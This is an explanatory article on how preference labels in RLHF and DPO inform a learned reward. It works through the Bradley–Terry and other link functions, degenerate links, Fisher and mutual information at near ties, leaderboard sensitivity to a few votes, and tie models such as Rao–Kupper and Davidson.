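# When preference labels carry no information about reward

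## How preference labels are used to learn a reward

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book (Lambert, 2026), gives two possible replies to a user who tells a chatbot that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick run-through and picking out the one or two points that matter most. If an annotator chooses the second, the label consists of that choice, the prompt and the two replies. It contains no grade for either reply and no reason for the choice.

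Many annotators choose from more than two options. Those who labelled *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset from 2025, picked one of six grades, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, or declared neither response valid. They could not record a tie. Other projects use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. But developers often discard the grades before training. Lambert notes that even developers who collected answers on an eight-point scale reduced them to a binary choice between the first response and the second.

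### From labels to a language model

Developers collect these labels because they usually cannot write down what makes an answer good, while people can often say which of two answers is better. The standard way to use the labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train its InstructGPT models. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each pair in a ranking counted as one comparison, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. The researchers then took a language model, removed the final layer that predicts words, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and a response. They trained this reward model to give the preferred response in each pair a higher number than the rejected one. Finally, a language model wrote responses, the reward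 model scored them, and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, made high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept the language model from changing too much, since a reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. The method still has an implicit reward, which depends on how much more probable the trained model makes a response than the frozen copy does. Switching to DPO therefore does not solve the problem of labels that carry no information about reward.

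The Bradley–Terry model, the usual choice for reward models, is also used to rank finished chatbots. On the website Arena, users type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site uses Bradley–Terry to turn these votes into ratings. LMArena's open-source code, *Arena-Rank*, does the fitting. Each chatbot gets one score, and any two scores determine how often one chatbot should beat the other, as Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*.

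Chatbot arenas have far more data per score than reward models do. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite an arena with 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million votes, or over 26,000 contests per chatbot. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison. A single label isn't enough to determine a response's reward, so the reward model has to compute the reward from features of the text. What it learns from one pair therefore also affects the rewards it gives to similar responses.

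### Reward gaps and the Bradley–Terry model

The reward r(x, y) is a number for how good response y is as an answer to prompt x. Nobody observes it. The method assumes that it lies behind the labels, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, is careful to treat it as a modelling device and not as human values themselves. The labels bear on the reward gap, the reward of one response minus the reward of the other:

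Δ = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

A link function F turns this gap into the probability that the annotator chooses the first response, F(Δ).

Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions under which preferences are probabilistic even though one response really is better. Each annotator judges a response by its true reward plus a personal bias, and picks the response with the higher total. Biases vary from person to person, so when the true rewards are close, many annotators pick the worse response. The distribution of the differences in bias determines the shape of F. A logistic distribution gives the Bradley–Terry model, and a Gaussian gives an older model due to the psychologist Thurstone. The same curves follow if annotators agree perfectly about reward but choose with some randomness.

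Bradley and Terry's 1952 model gives each item a positive strength and lets it win with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward turns that share into the logistic function of the gap:

F(Δ) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

A gap of 0 gives a choice probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. The gap is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the better response, so those odds are about 2.7 to 1 at a gap of 1 and about 55 to 1 at a gap of 4.

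The inferred reward gaps depend on the link function. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer one response in a first pair and 98.2% in a second. The corresponding reward gaps are 1 and 4 under the logistic link, and about 0.62 and 2.10 under Thurstone's Gaussian link with a standard deviation of one. The difference is more than a change of units, because the second gap is 4 times the first under the logistic link and 3.4 times under the Gaussian link.

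Fitting a reward model means searching for the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. Let Δᵢ be the reward of the chosen response in pair i minus the reward of the rejected one. The log-likelihood of n labels is

ℓ = log σ(Δ₁) + log σ(Δ₂) + … + log σ(Δₙ)

and the training loss is −ℓ/n. If the reward model currently places the chosen response 0, 1 or 4 above the rejected one, that label adds 0.69, 0.31 or 0.02 to the sum behind the loss. If it places the chosen response 4 *below*, the label adds 4.02. The force with which a label pushes the two rewards apart is 1 − σ(Δᵢ), which is 0.50 at a gap of 0 and only 0.02 at a gap of 4. Training thus concentrates on the pairs that the reward model has in the wrong order or can barely separate. DPO has the same weighting, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without it could make the language model break down.

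If ten annotators compare the two replies to the panicking presenter and seven choose the warm one, the log-likelihood is 7 log σ(Δ) + 3 log(1 − σ(Δ)). It is highest when σ(Δ) is 0.7, which corresponds to a reward gap Δ of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With only one label, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, and the estimate stays finite because the same network must also fit every other pair. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves Δ unchanged, so the labels cannot determine the rewards' absolute level. This is the simplest of several limits on what the labels can recover.

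DPO keeps this loss and substitutes another expression for the gap. The reinforcement learning step of RLHF looks for the language model π with the highest expected reward, minus β times a measure of its distance from the reference model π_ref (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). That problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) would require a sum over all possible responses, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another:

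Δ = β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]

With β = 0.1, if training doubles a language model's probability of giving the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit reward gap is 0.14, which corresponds to a choice probability of 0.53.

### What happens when the link is flat

Learning a reward from preference labels means inverting the link function to infer how much better one response is than another from how often people choose it. This is possible only if the choice probability changes whenever the difference in reward changes.

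Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, invert F explicitly. Their algorithm has multiple evaluators compare the same two outputs, takes the share who chose the first, and applies the inverse of F to estimate the gap. For this they assume that F is strictly increasing over the whole range of possible gaps and that the slope of its inverse never exceeds a fixed constant. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, make much the same assumption by requiring the slope of F to stay above a positive constant.

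The inverse of the link function F converts an observed share of choices into an estimated reward gap. The bound on its slope matters because the slope multiplies any error in the share. For the logistic link, the slope is 1/[p(1 − p)] at choice probability p. At an even split the slope is 4, so an error of one percentage point in the share shifts the estimated gap by 0.04. At a gap of 4 the slope is about 57, and the same error shifts the estimate by roughly 0.6. Where F is flat, it has no inverse, and one observed share is compatible with an interval of gaps.

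*Sign-SZPO* (2025) argues that most preference-based algorithms, including DPO, assume a known link function and perform poorly when that assumption is wrong. It instead estimates only the sign of the difference in value between two policies, which doesn't depend on the exact link function. But this still fails if the choice probability is one half when the difference in value is far from zero, because no number of labels will then show which policy is better.

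A *degenerate link* is flat over some or all reward gaps, so changing the gap there does not change the labels. If F is plotted with the gap on the horizontal axis and the choice probability on the vertical axis, the logistic link is a smooth S-shaped curve that crosses one half at a gap of zero.

If an annotator is indifferent between responses of nearly equal quality, the S-shaped curve is flat in the middle. The probability of preferring one response stays at one half until the quality gap is large enough to matter to the annotator, and only then starts to rise. If the annotator clicks at random, without regard to the responses, the whole curve becomes a horizontal line at one half. Saturation flattens the curve at the ends, because once one response is plainly better, improving it further doesn't make the annotator more likely to choose it.

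The table gives choice probabilities for a simple version of each. The indifferent annotator's curve stays at one half up to a gap of 0.5, then follows a logistic curve shifted by 0.5. The saturated curve is logistic up to a gap of 4 and then stops rising.

| Reward gap | Logistic link | Indifference | Random clicking | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
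| 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.982 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.500 | 0.982 |

The curve for a near tie, a pair whose true reward gap is close to zero, is quite different from the curve for indifference, although the two are easy to confuse because annotators split almost evenly in both cases. Under the logistic link, the curve at a near tie is close to one half but steep, with a slope of 0.25, its maximum. If the gap is 0.2 instead of 0, about 550 out of 1,000 labels will favour the better response instead of 500, and chance typically moves that count by only about 16. A near tie is therefore not degenerate, and Fisher information, the usual measure of how sharply one label responds to a small change in the gap, is at its maximum there.

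### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Maximum likelihood produces a single best estimate of the reward. To express how uncertain that estimate is, we need a probability distribution over the possible rewards. A coin example can show how labels change this distribution.

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 73% of the time, and we consider the two equally likely. These starting probabilities are the *prior*. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed tosses under each hypothesis. To get the *posterior*, we multiply the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis, then rescale the results so they sum to one. After a single head, the probability that the coin is biased rises from 50% to 59%. After eight heads in ten tosses, it is 86%.

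The coin problem can be restated as a preference problem. The fair coin corresponds to a pair of responses with a reward gap of 0, the biased coin to a pair with a gap of 1 under the Bradley–Terry model, and each toss to a label from a different annotator. Feng and Fu write their posterior in the same form, as the prior multiplied by one factor of F for every label, but it covers a large class of candidate value functions, which determine the rewards, rather than two hypotheses.

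If annotators click at random, either label has a probability of 0.5 whether the reward gap is 0 or 1. Each label therefore multiplies the probability of both hypotheses by 0.5, and this factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The posterior equals the prior, no matter how many labels are collected.

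## How much one label says about reward, and why near ties still inform

Unlike a random click, a label from someone who reads both responses usually changes the posterior over reward. How much it changes depends on the reward gap and on what one wants to know about that gap. The two standard measures are Fisher information, which describes how precisely one can estimate the size of a gap from labels, and mutual information, which describes how much uncertainty about reward a label removes on average, given a prior.

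### Fisher information

Suppose n annotators label the same pair, and each chooses the first response with probability p. The share who choose it varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by the slope of the link function, F′(Δ), turns an error in the share into an error in the estimated gap. With many labels, the standard error of the gap is therefore

√(p(1 − p)/n) / F′(Δ) = 1 / √(n · I(Δ)), where I(Δ) = F′(Δ)² / [p(1 − p)]

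I(Δ) is the Fisher information in one label. It adds up over independent labels, so four times as many labels halve the standard error.

For the logistic link the formula becomes very simple. The slope of σ(Δ) is exp(−Δ)/(1 + exp(−Δ))², which is p times 1 − p. Squaring it and dividing by p(1 − p) leaves

I(Δ) = p(1 − p)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the Fisher information in one label about the reward gap is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. For estimating the size of a gap, one label at a near tie therefore gives about as much information as 14 labels at a gap of 4.

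The expression p(1 − p) is also the variance of a single label, so under the logistic link the labels that are hardest to predict are the most informative about the gap. This depends on the slope of the logistic curve being equal to the variance, and it does not hold in general. When an annotator clicks at random, the variance is still 0.25, but the slope is zero, so the label carries no information about the gap.

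### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how unpredictable a label is. If the first response wins with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which reaches its maximum of one bit at an even split. Mutual information subtracts the part of this unpredictability that would remain even if the reward gap were known:

mutual information = H(label) − average of H(label | Δ) over the prior

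Here H stands for entropy. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) used this form to decide which comparisons to request. The form equals the expected fall in the posterior's entropy but is much easier to calculate, because a label has only two possible values while the posterior may range over a whole space of functions.

If a pair's reward gap is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the first response wins 61.6% of the time overall, so the label has an entropy of 0.96 bits. Knowing the gap would reduce the average entropy only to 0.92 bits. The label therefore carries about 0.04 bits about the gap, and the rest is noise. Since the initial uncertainty is one bit, determining the gap takes at least 24 labels.

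In the extreme case all of the entropy is noise. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, sets the probability of choosing the first response at σ(η + βΔ), where β is how strongly the reward gap affects the choice and η is a fixed lean towards one side. His Proposition 4 states that if both are zero, the label is a fair coin with a full bit of entropy and no information about reward. For small β, the mutual information is approximately

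½ · σ(η)(1 − σ(η)) · β² · Var(Δ)

in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. Suppose there is no lean and the gap is equally likely to be 1 or −1. With β = 1, a label carries 0.16 bits about which response is better. With β = 0.1, as might happen if annotators paid little attention, it carries 0.002 bits. The labels split evenly between the two positions in both cases, and their entropy is one bit in both.

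This matters when choosing which pairs to send to annotators. A common rule is to pick the pairs with the highest entropy, where the current reward model predicts close to 50–50. Houlsby and colleagues point out that this rule does not separate uncertainty about the reward from noise in the answers, so it can keep selecting pairs whose labels are just noisy. They instead look for pairs on which plausible reward functions disagree. If half of the plausible functions put the first response 4 ahead and the other half put it 4 behind, one label carries 0.87 bits of information. If they all put the gap at exactly 0, the label is noisier but carries no information, because the functions already agree about that pair.

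Fisher information would still be 0.25 in that last case, because it measures how sensitive labels are to the gap regardless of what is already known.

### Near ties are the worst pairs for order and the best for size

The table assumes the Bradley–Terry model and independent annotators who all label the same pair. The fourth column gives the smallest odd number of labels at which a majority vote picks the better response at least 95% of the time. The number for the smallest gap is rounded.

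| True gap | Choice probability | Fisher information per label | Labels needed to find the better response | Standard error of the gap after 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | neither is better | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.249 | about 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.38 |

With 400 labels, we measure the gap most precisely for the pairs that need the most labels to put in order. Those pairs need more labels because finding the order requires more precision when the gap is small. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) base their analysis of accuracy in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* on the fact that an estimate has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true gap. For the estimate of a 0.1 gap to be positive 95% of the time, its standard error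 has to be about 0.06, which takes some 1,080 labels even at nearly 0.25 units of information per label. At a gap of 4, 400 labels give a poor standard error of 0.38, but the gap is still more than ten standard errors from zero.

Majority voting is the best possible test for telling a gap of δ from a gap of −δ, so no other way of counting the votes would need fewer labels. Xing shows that any such test with at most a 5% chance of error needs at least 3.24/δ² labels when δ is small and β is 1, which is 324 labels for a gap of 0.1. The bound is loose, since majority voting needs over three times as many, but it scales correctly with δ, so halving a small gap quadruples the number of labels needed.

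Knowing the shape of the link function doesn't help much with ranking items either. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, 2016) analyses an algorithm that ranks items by counting each item's wins and uses confidence intervals to decide whether to stop or compare another pair. The number of comparisons it needs is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum, and assuming a Bradley–Terry or Thurstone curve can save at most a logarithmic factor. Estimating the size of a gap, however, requires assuming a curve.

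Near ties are best for measuring the size of a gap when the goal is a small absolute error. If a developer wants to know a gap to within 10% of its value, near ties are bad at that too, because 10% of a 0.1 gap is only 0.01. The quantity to maximise is then Δ² · p(1 − p), which peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the gap takes about 230 labels at that peak, about 350 at a gap of 4, and about 40,000 at a gap of 0.1.

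A single label reveals almost nothing about the size of the reward gap, whether large or small, unless one already knows which response is better. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the gap, so its true size was known. One choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The closer bar appeared equally often in each position, so a single choice of left or right does not show whether the gap was large or small.

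How often annotators agree reflects the size of the reward gap between two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two annotators who label the same pair agree 50% of the time at a gap of 0, 61% at a gap of 1 and 96% at a gap of 4. A reward model's training data rarely includes repeated labels for the same pair, so the model has to infer the size of the gap from different pairs with similar features.

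### Which question training asks

Training a Bradley–Terry reward model is mostly a matter of estimating the size of the reward gap between two options. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, minimising the usual loss matches the predicted choice probabilities to the true ones as closely as the model allows. A small error e in the predicted gap adds about ½ · p(1 − p) · e² to the loss, where p is the true choice probability. If the true gap is 0.1, predicting 0.3 and predicting −0.1 both add about 0.005, although only −0.1 gets the order wrong. At a true gap of 4, an error of 0.2 adds a fourteenth as much.

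Accuracy, the usual test score for reward models, depends only on how a model orders responses. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model also needs only the order to pick the best of several responses, since any rescaling that preserves the order picks the same one. They suggest that the calibrated probabilities Bradley–Terry aims for may be a harder target than necessary. But their argument doesn't extend to the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. The exact solution there multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(Δ/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so stretching a gap changes how strongly the language model favours one response even if the order stays the same.

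The two questions lead to opposite advice about which pairs to label, and Sun and colleagues give both kinds. They recommend comparing responses that are relatively close in reward, because their error bound for the estimated gap has p(1 − p) in the denominator. They also recommend comparing responses to *different* prompts, partly because the gaps are then larger on average and annotators choose the better response more often. If gaps follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1, about 67% of Bradley–Terry labels favour the better response. With a standard deviation of 3.2, about 84% do.

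Pukdee and colleagues simulated 16 responses, with true rewards from a small neural network, to test how small reward gaps affect learning their order. They trained one reward model on labels generated from these rewards and another on labels from evenly spaced rewards in the same order. Even spacing makes the smallest gap as large as possible. The second model was clearly more accurate when labels were scarce, mostly on the pairs that had been closest together, and its advantage shrank as labels accumulated. When the researchers scaled all the rewards down far enough, choosing better comparisons no longer improved accuracy.

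Developers can't just leave out the close pairs, because those may be the ones they care about. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies data in which the preferred response is the best of N samples from a language model. Raising N widens every gap in the reward that such data define, which makes the reward easier to learn. But the gap between two responses grows faster when more of the model's other responses fall between them in reward, so close pairs benefit least. According to the paper, the most important distinctions in reasoning tasks are between correct solutions and plausible near-misses.

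### Two kinds of near tie

So far, each pair's reward gap has been unrelated to the others. Once rewards depend on features of the text, two near ties with the same even split can differ greatly in how informative their labels are about reward.

In the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let x be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and w the vector of weights, so that Δ = w·x. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the Fisher information about the weights, to which each label contributes

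p(1 − p) · xxᵀ

The product xxᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is xᵢxⱼ. The factor p(1 − p) is large when the outcome is uncertain, and xxᵀ is large when the responses differ. A good comparison needs both. Shen and colleagues compare a pair in which one response is clearly better to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about either player.

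When two responses are nearly identical, the outcome is uncertain, but the feature difference x is close to zero, so the label carries almost no information about reward. The outcome is just as uncertain for *offsetting* responses, whose merits and faults cancel, but their x is large. An even split of labels between them shows how much of one feature makes up for a given amount of another.

Suppose a reward depends on accuracy and warmth, and the true weights are 1 per point of accuracy and 0.5 per point of warmth. In an offsetting pair, the first response is one point more accurate and the second is two points warmer, so x = (1, −2) and the gap is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. In a near-identical pair, the differences are a tenth as large: x = (0.1, −0.2), and the gap is again 0. One label contributes these matrices:

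| Pair | x | Gap | Information from one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsetting | (1, −2) | 0 | [0.25, −0.5; −0.5, 1] |
| Near-identical | (0.1, −0.2) | 0 | [0.0025, −0.005; −0.005, 0.01] |

Every entry of the information matrix is 100 times smaller for the near-identical pair. With 400 labels, the standard error of the gap is 0.10 for either pair. For the offsetting pair, the gap is w₁ − 2w₂, so the labels show fairly precisely that a point of accuracy is worth two points of warmth. For the near-identical pair, the gap is a tenth of w₁ − 2w₂, so the standard error of w₁ − 2w₂ is 1.0. Reducing it to 0.10 would take 40,000 labels.

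The offsetting pair alone can't determine the scale of the weights, because accuracy and warmth weights of (1, 0.5), (2, 1) and (0, 0) all predict an even split. Adding 400 labels on a pair that differs only by one point of accuracy, where the reward gap is 1, gives an estimate of the accuracy weight with a standard error of 0.11. Combining these labels with those on the offsetting pair gives the warmth weight, 0.5, with a standard error of 0.08. If the near-identical pair replaces the offsetting one, the standard error of the warmth weight is 0.50, which is too large to rule out that annotators are indifferent to warmth.

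The same distinction appears in the preference model of Houlsby and colleagues, which has no explicit weights. The prior variance of the reward gap between two responses is the sum of the variances of their rewards, minus twice their covariance. As the responses become identical, this variance falls to zero, and so does the mutual information between the label and the reward gap, while the label's entropy stays at one bit.

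Shen and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters in practice. They compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using responses from three language models to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An existing reward model replaced the annotators and served as the ground truth. The best methods were two versions of D-optimal design, which chooses pairs to maximise the determinant of the summed information matrix. This favours pairs that are both uncertain and varied. Choosing by entropy alone did worse. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts improved every method, and the entropy method most. This is probably because two answers to the same prompt with similar predicted rewards are often similar texts, whereas answers to different prompts differ in many features even when their rewards match. It is less clear how well this carries over to human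 annotators, because judging answers to unrelated prompts is an odd task for a person.

The variety of features in a dataset also affects how well a reward model generalises. Pukdee and colleagues define a dataset's *connectivity* as, roughly, how strongly its comparisons constrain the reward differences that matter in a given test. In a linear model, connectivity depends on the direction in feature space that the vectors x cover least. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. The model trained on SHP had the smallest reward gaps but reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for HH-RLHF and 74.8% for PKU-SafeRLHF. SHP's connectivity was over four times that of HH-RLHF and about 18 times that of PKU-SafeRLHF. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself did best, at 82.2%,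 with less connectivity and larger gaps than SHP. Four datasets are few, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test, but the results suggest that large gaps can't make up for comparisons that cover the wrong features.

Market researchers have long used offsetting pairs in conjoint analysis, a method for inferring how much buyers value each feature of a product. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, give the textbook case, in which products can have two features, worth w₁ and w₂. Comparing a product that has only the first feature with one that has only the second reveals w₁ − w₂.

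Hauser and Toubia also found a problem with searching for near ties. Some survey software asks respondents to rate how strongly they prefer one product, then picks the next pair to look as balanced as possible given the answers so far. A pair may look balanced only because of an error in an earlier answer, so the software tends to select for errors. In a simulation with 1,000 respondents, the smallest feature value came out 18% too high and the largest about 12% too high, which distorts the exchange rates between features. One solution they recommend is to ask respondents only which product they prefer, not how strongly. Preference datasets with graded labels could have the same bias if developers used the grades to pick the next pairs.

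### A near tie at the top of a leaderboard

Users of chatbot leaderboards mostly care about the order of the models. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes one would have to remove to change the leader.

Because testing every subset of votes would take far too long, the researchers estimated how much each vote affected the score difference between two closely ranked models. They then removed the votes that did most to keep the higher one ahead and refitted the Bradley–Terry model without them. The refit confirmed every reported change of rank, but the search can miss smaller subsets, so removing even fewer votes may be enough to change the ranking.

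In a dataset of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes swapped the first- and second-placed models, both preview versions of GPT-4. Both votes were upsets in which one of the GPT-4 versions lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13b in one case and StripedHyena-Nous-7b in the other. When the researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it judged GPT-4's answer clearly better both times. Upsets are natural candidates for removal because surprising results affect the fitted scores most. A nearly impossible loss has about twice the effect of a loss to an equal.

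| Dataset | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

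These are worst cases, with the votes picked in hindsight. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the human Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed a random 0.1%, it stayed on top in 97% of trials. In the other datasets, removing a random 1% never changed the leader. Chatbot Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking, in which models share a rank if their confidence intervals overlap. Changing the set of models in first place in that ranking required removing 29 votes.

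This can happen even when the votes are of ordinary quality. Together they put the estimated difference between the two GPT-4 versions close to zero, so a couple of upsets can decide its sign. When the researchers deleted all contests involving the second-placed model, which left the leader's nearest rival further behind, overturning the leader took 38 votes. Deleting the second- to fifth-placed models raised the number to 63.

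MT-bench was by far the most robust of the chatbot datasets, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert annotators and carefully written questions. But it also compares only six models, so the gap between the top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, may have been wider than in the other datasets.

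## Indifference, declared ties and missing opinions

An annotator who has to choose between two responses produces a label even without a preference. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and two chatbots answer "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", an annotator may judge the answers equally good and pick one arbitrarily. One of two long summaries of the same article may be slightly clearer, but by too little for the annotator to notice. An annotator without medical training may have no idea which of two answers about drug doses is better, although one could be dangerous.

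If annotators pick arbitrarily, the labels split evenly for all three pairs. But the reward gap is zero for the capital, small for the summaries and possibly very large for the drug doses. A tie button would help with the first two pairs. It could make the third worse, because annotators who don't know which dose is right may press it too, and the reward model would then learn that the two answers are equally good.

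### Differences too small to notice

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the standard account of unnoticeable differences in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). His example is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Someone prepares 401 cups, starting at one cube and adding a hundredth of a cube more each time. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last, so this kind of indifference is not transitive.

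In a *semiorder*, a person prefers one option to another only if it is better by more than a fixed threshold. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and an annotator's threshold is 0.5. The annotator is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but prefers C to A. If a tie meant equal reward, these three judgments would contradict each other.

Comparisons with a third response can put two responses in order even if nobody can tell them apart directly. If C is better than A by more than the threshold, but isn't better than B by that much, then B must be better than A. This only works if the annotator applies the same threshold every time and makes no mistakes.

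### Answers without an opinion

Survey researchers call an answer from someone who holds no opinion a *non-attitude*. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions on different occasions correlated only weakly on several issues, as if many of them had answered at random. Jon Krosnick suggested in 1991 that people may answer anyway because, for example, they want to be cooperative or don't want to look ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey substantially changes the distribution of answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Position* and argue that many RLHF labels may not reflect genuine preferences either.

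Annotators have the same reasons to answer, and they are paid to do so. Still, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract political question, and that many labels probably reflect stable preferences. They expect problems mainly when annotators judge things like political neutrality, harmfulness or emotional support.

An annotator who changes their answer may still have an opinion. Someone who firmly believes that two responses are equal will pick different ones on different days if the form has no tie option. Others construct a preference on the spot, based on whatever seems important at that moment. If such a person picks the first response in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues agree that it is reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to a reward gap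 of 1.1.

### Models with room for ties

Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1967 by adding a threshold of perception. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning. A judge perceives the reward gap with some random error, which follows a logistic distribution. If the perceived gap is above a threshold α, the judge chooses the first response. If it is below −α, the judge chooses the second, and anything in between is a tie:

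P(first) = σ(Δ − α)

P(second) = σ(−Δ − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(first) − P(second)

When α is zero, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. The threshold applies to the perceived gap between responses, so an annotator may prefer one of two equal responses or declare a tie between unequal ones.

Davidson's model from 1970 starts from a rule that Luce had proposed, under which the odds of one option beating another depend only on their strengths. The Bradley–Terry model follows this rule, with odds of exp(Δ), but Rao and Kupper's model does not. Davidson kept the rule and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

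P(first) = 1/D

P(tie) = 2ν · exp(−Δ/2) / D

P(second) = exp(−Δ) / D

where D = 1 + exp(−Δ) + 2ν · exp(−Δ/2), and ν determines how common ties are.

Chen, Yang and colleagues assume that equally good responses tie half the time, which gives α = log 3, or about 1.10, and ν = 1. With these values the models predict:

| Reward gap | Rao–Kupper: first / tie / second | Davidson: first / tie / second |
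|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.47 / 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.71 / 0.25 / 0.04 | 0.53 / 0.39 / 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.95 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.78 / 0.21 / 0.01 |

In both models, a tie is evidence that the gap is small. With an error-free threshold like Luce's, a tie would prove that the gap is no larger than the threshold. Suppose a gap is equally likely to be −2, 0 or 2, and five annotators all declare a tie. Under the Rao–Kupper model, the probability that the gap is 0 rises from 33% to 95%. If the annotators had to choose and flipped coins instead, a 3–2 split would raise that probability only to 62%. The coins also have a 3 in 8 chance of falling 4–1 or 5–0, and the posterior would then favour a nonzero gap even though none of the five noticed one.

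Fisher information shows the same loss. When two responses are equal, a label with a tie option carries 0.28 units of information about the gap between them under the Rao–Kupper model. If annotators flip a coin whenever they would have declared a tie, the label carries 0.14 units.

### When ties become coin flips

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens when developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to such coin flips. They assume that annotators follow the Rao–Kupper model, but that the form has no tie option and each would-be tie becomes a random choice. The first response then wins with probability P(first) + ½P(tie). With unlimited labels, the Bradley–Terry model matches this share exactly. The resulting estimate of the gap can be written as

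Δ̂ = log[(c + exp(Δ)) / (c + exp(−Δ))], where c = (exp(α) + exp(−α))/2

The estimate has the right sign but is always too small. With α = log 3, a true gap of 1 gives a share of 68% instead of 73%, so the estimate is 0.77. The shortfall is never more than log c, which here is 0.51. The estimate is a quarter too small for very small gaps and an eighth too small for a gap of 4.

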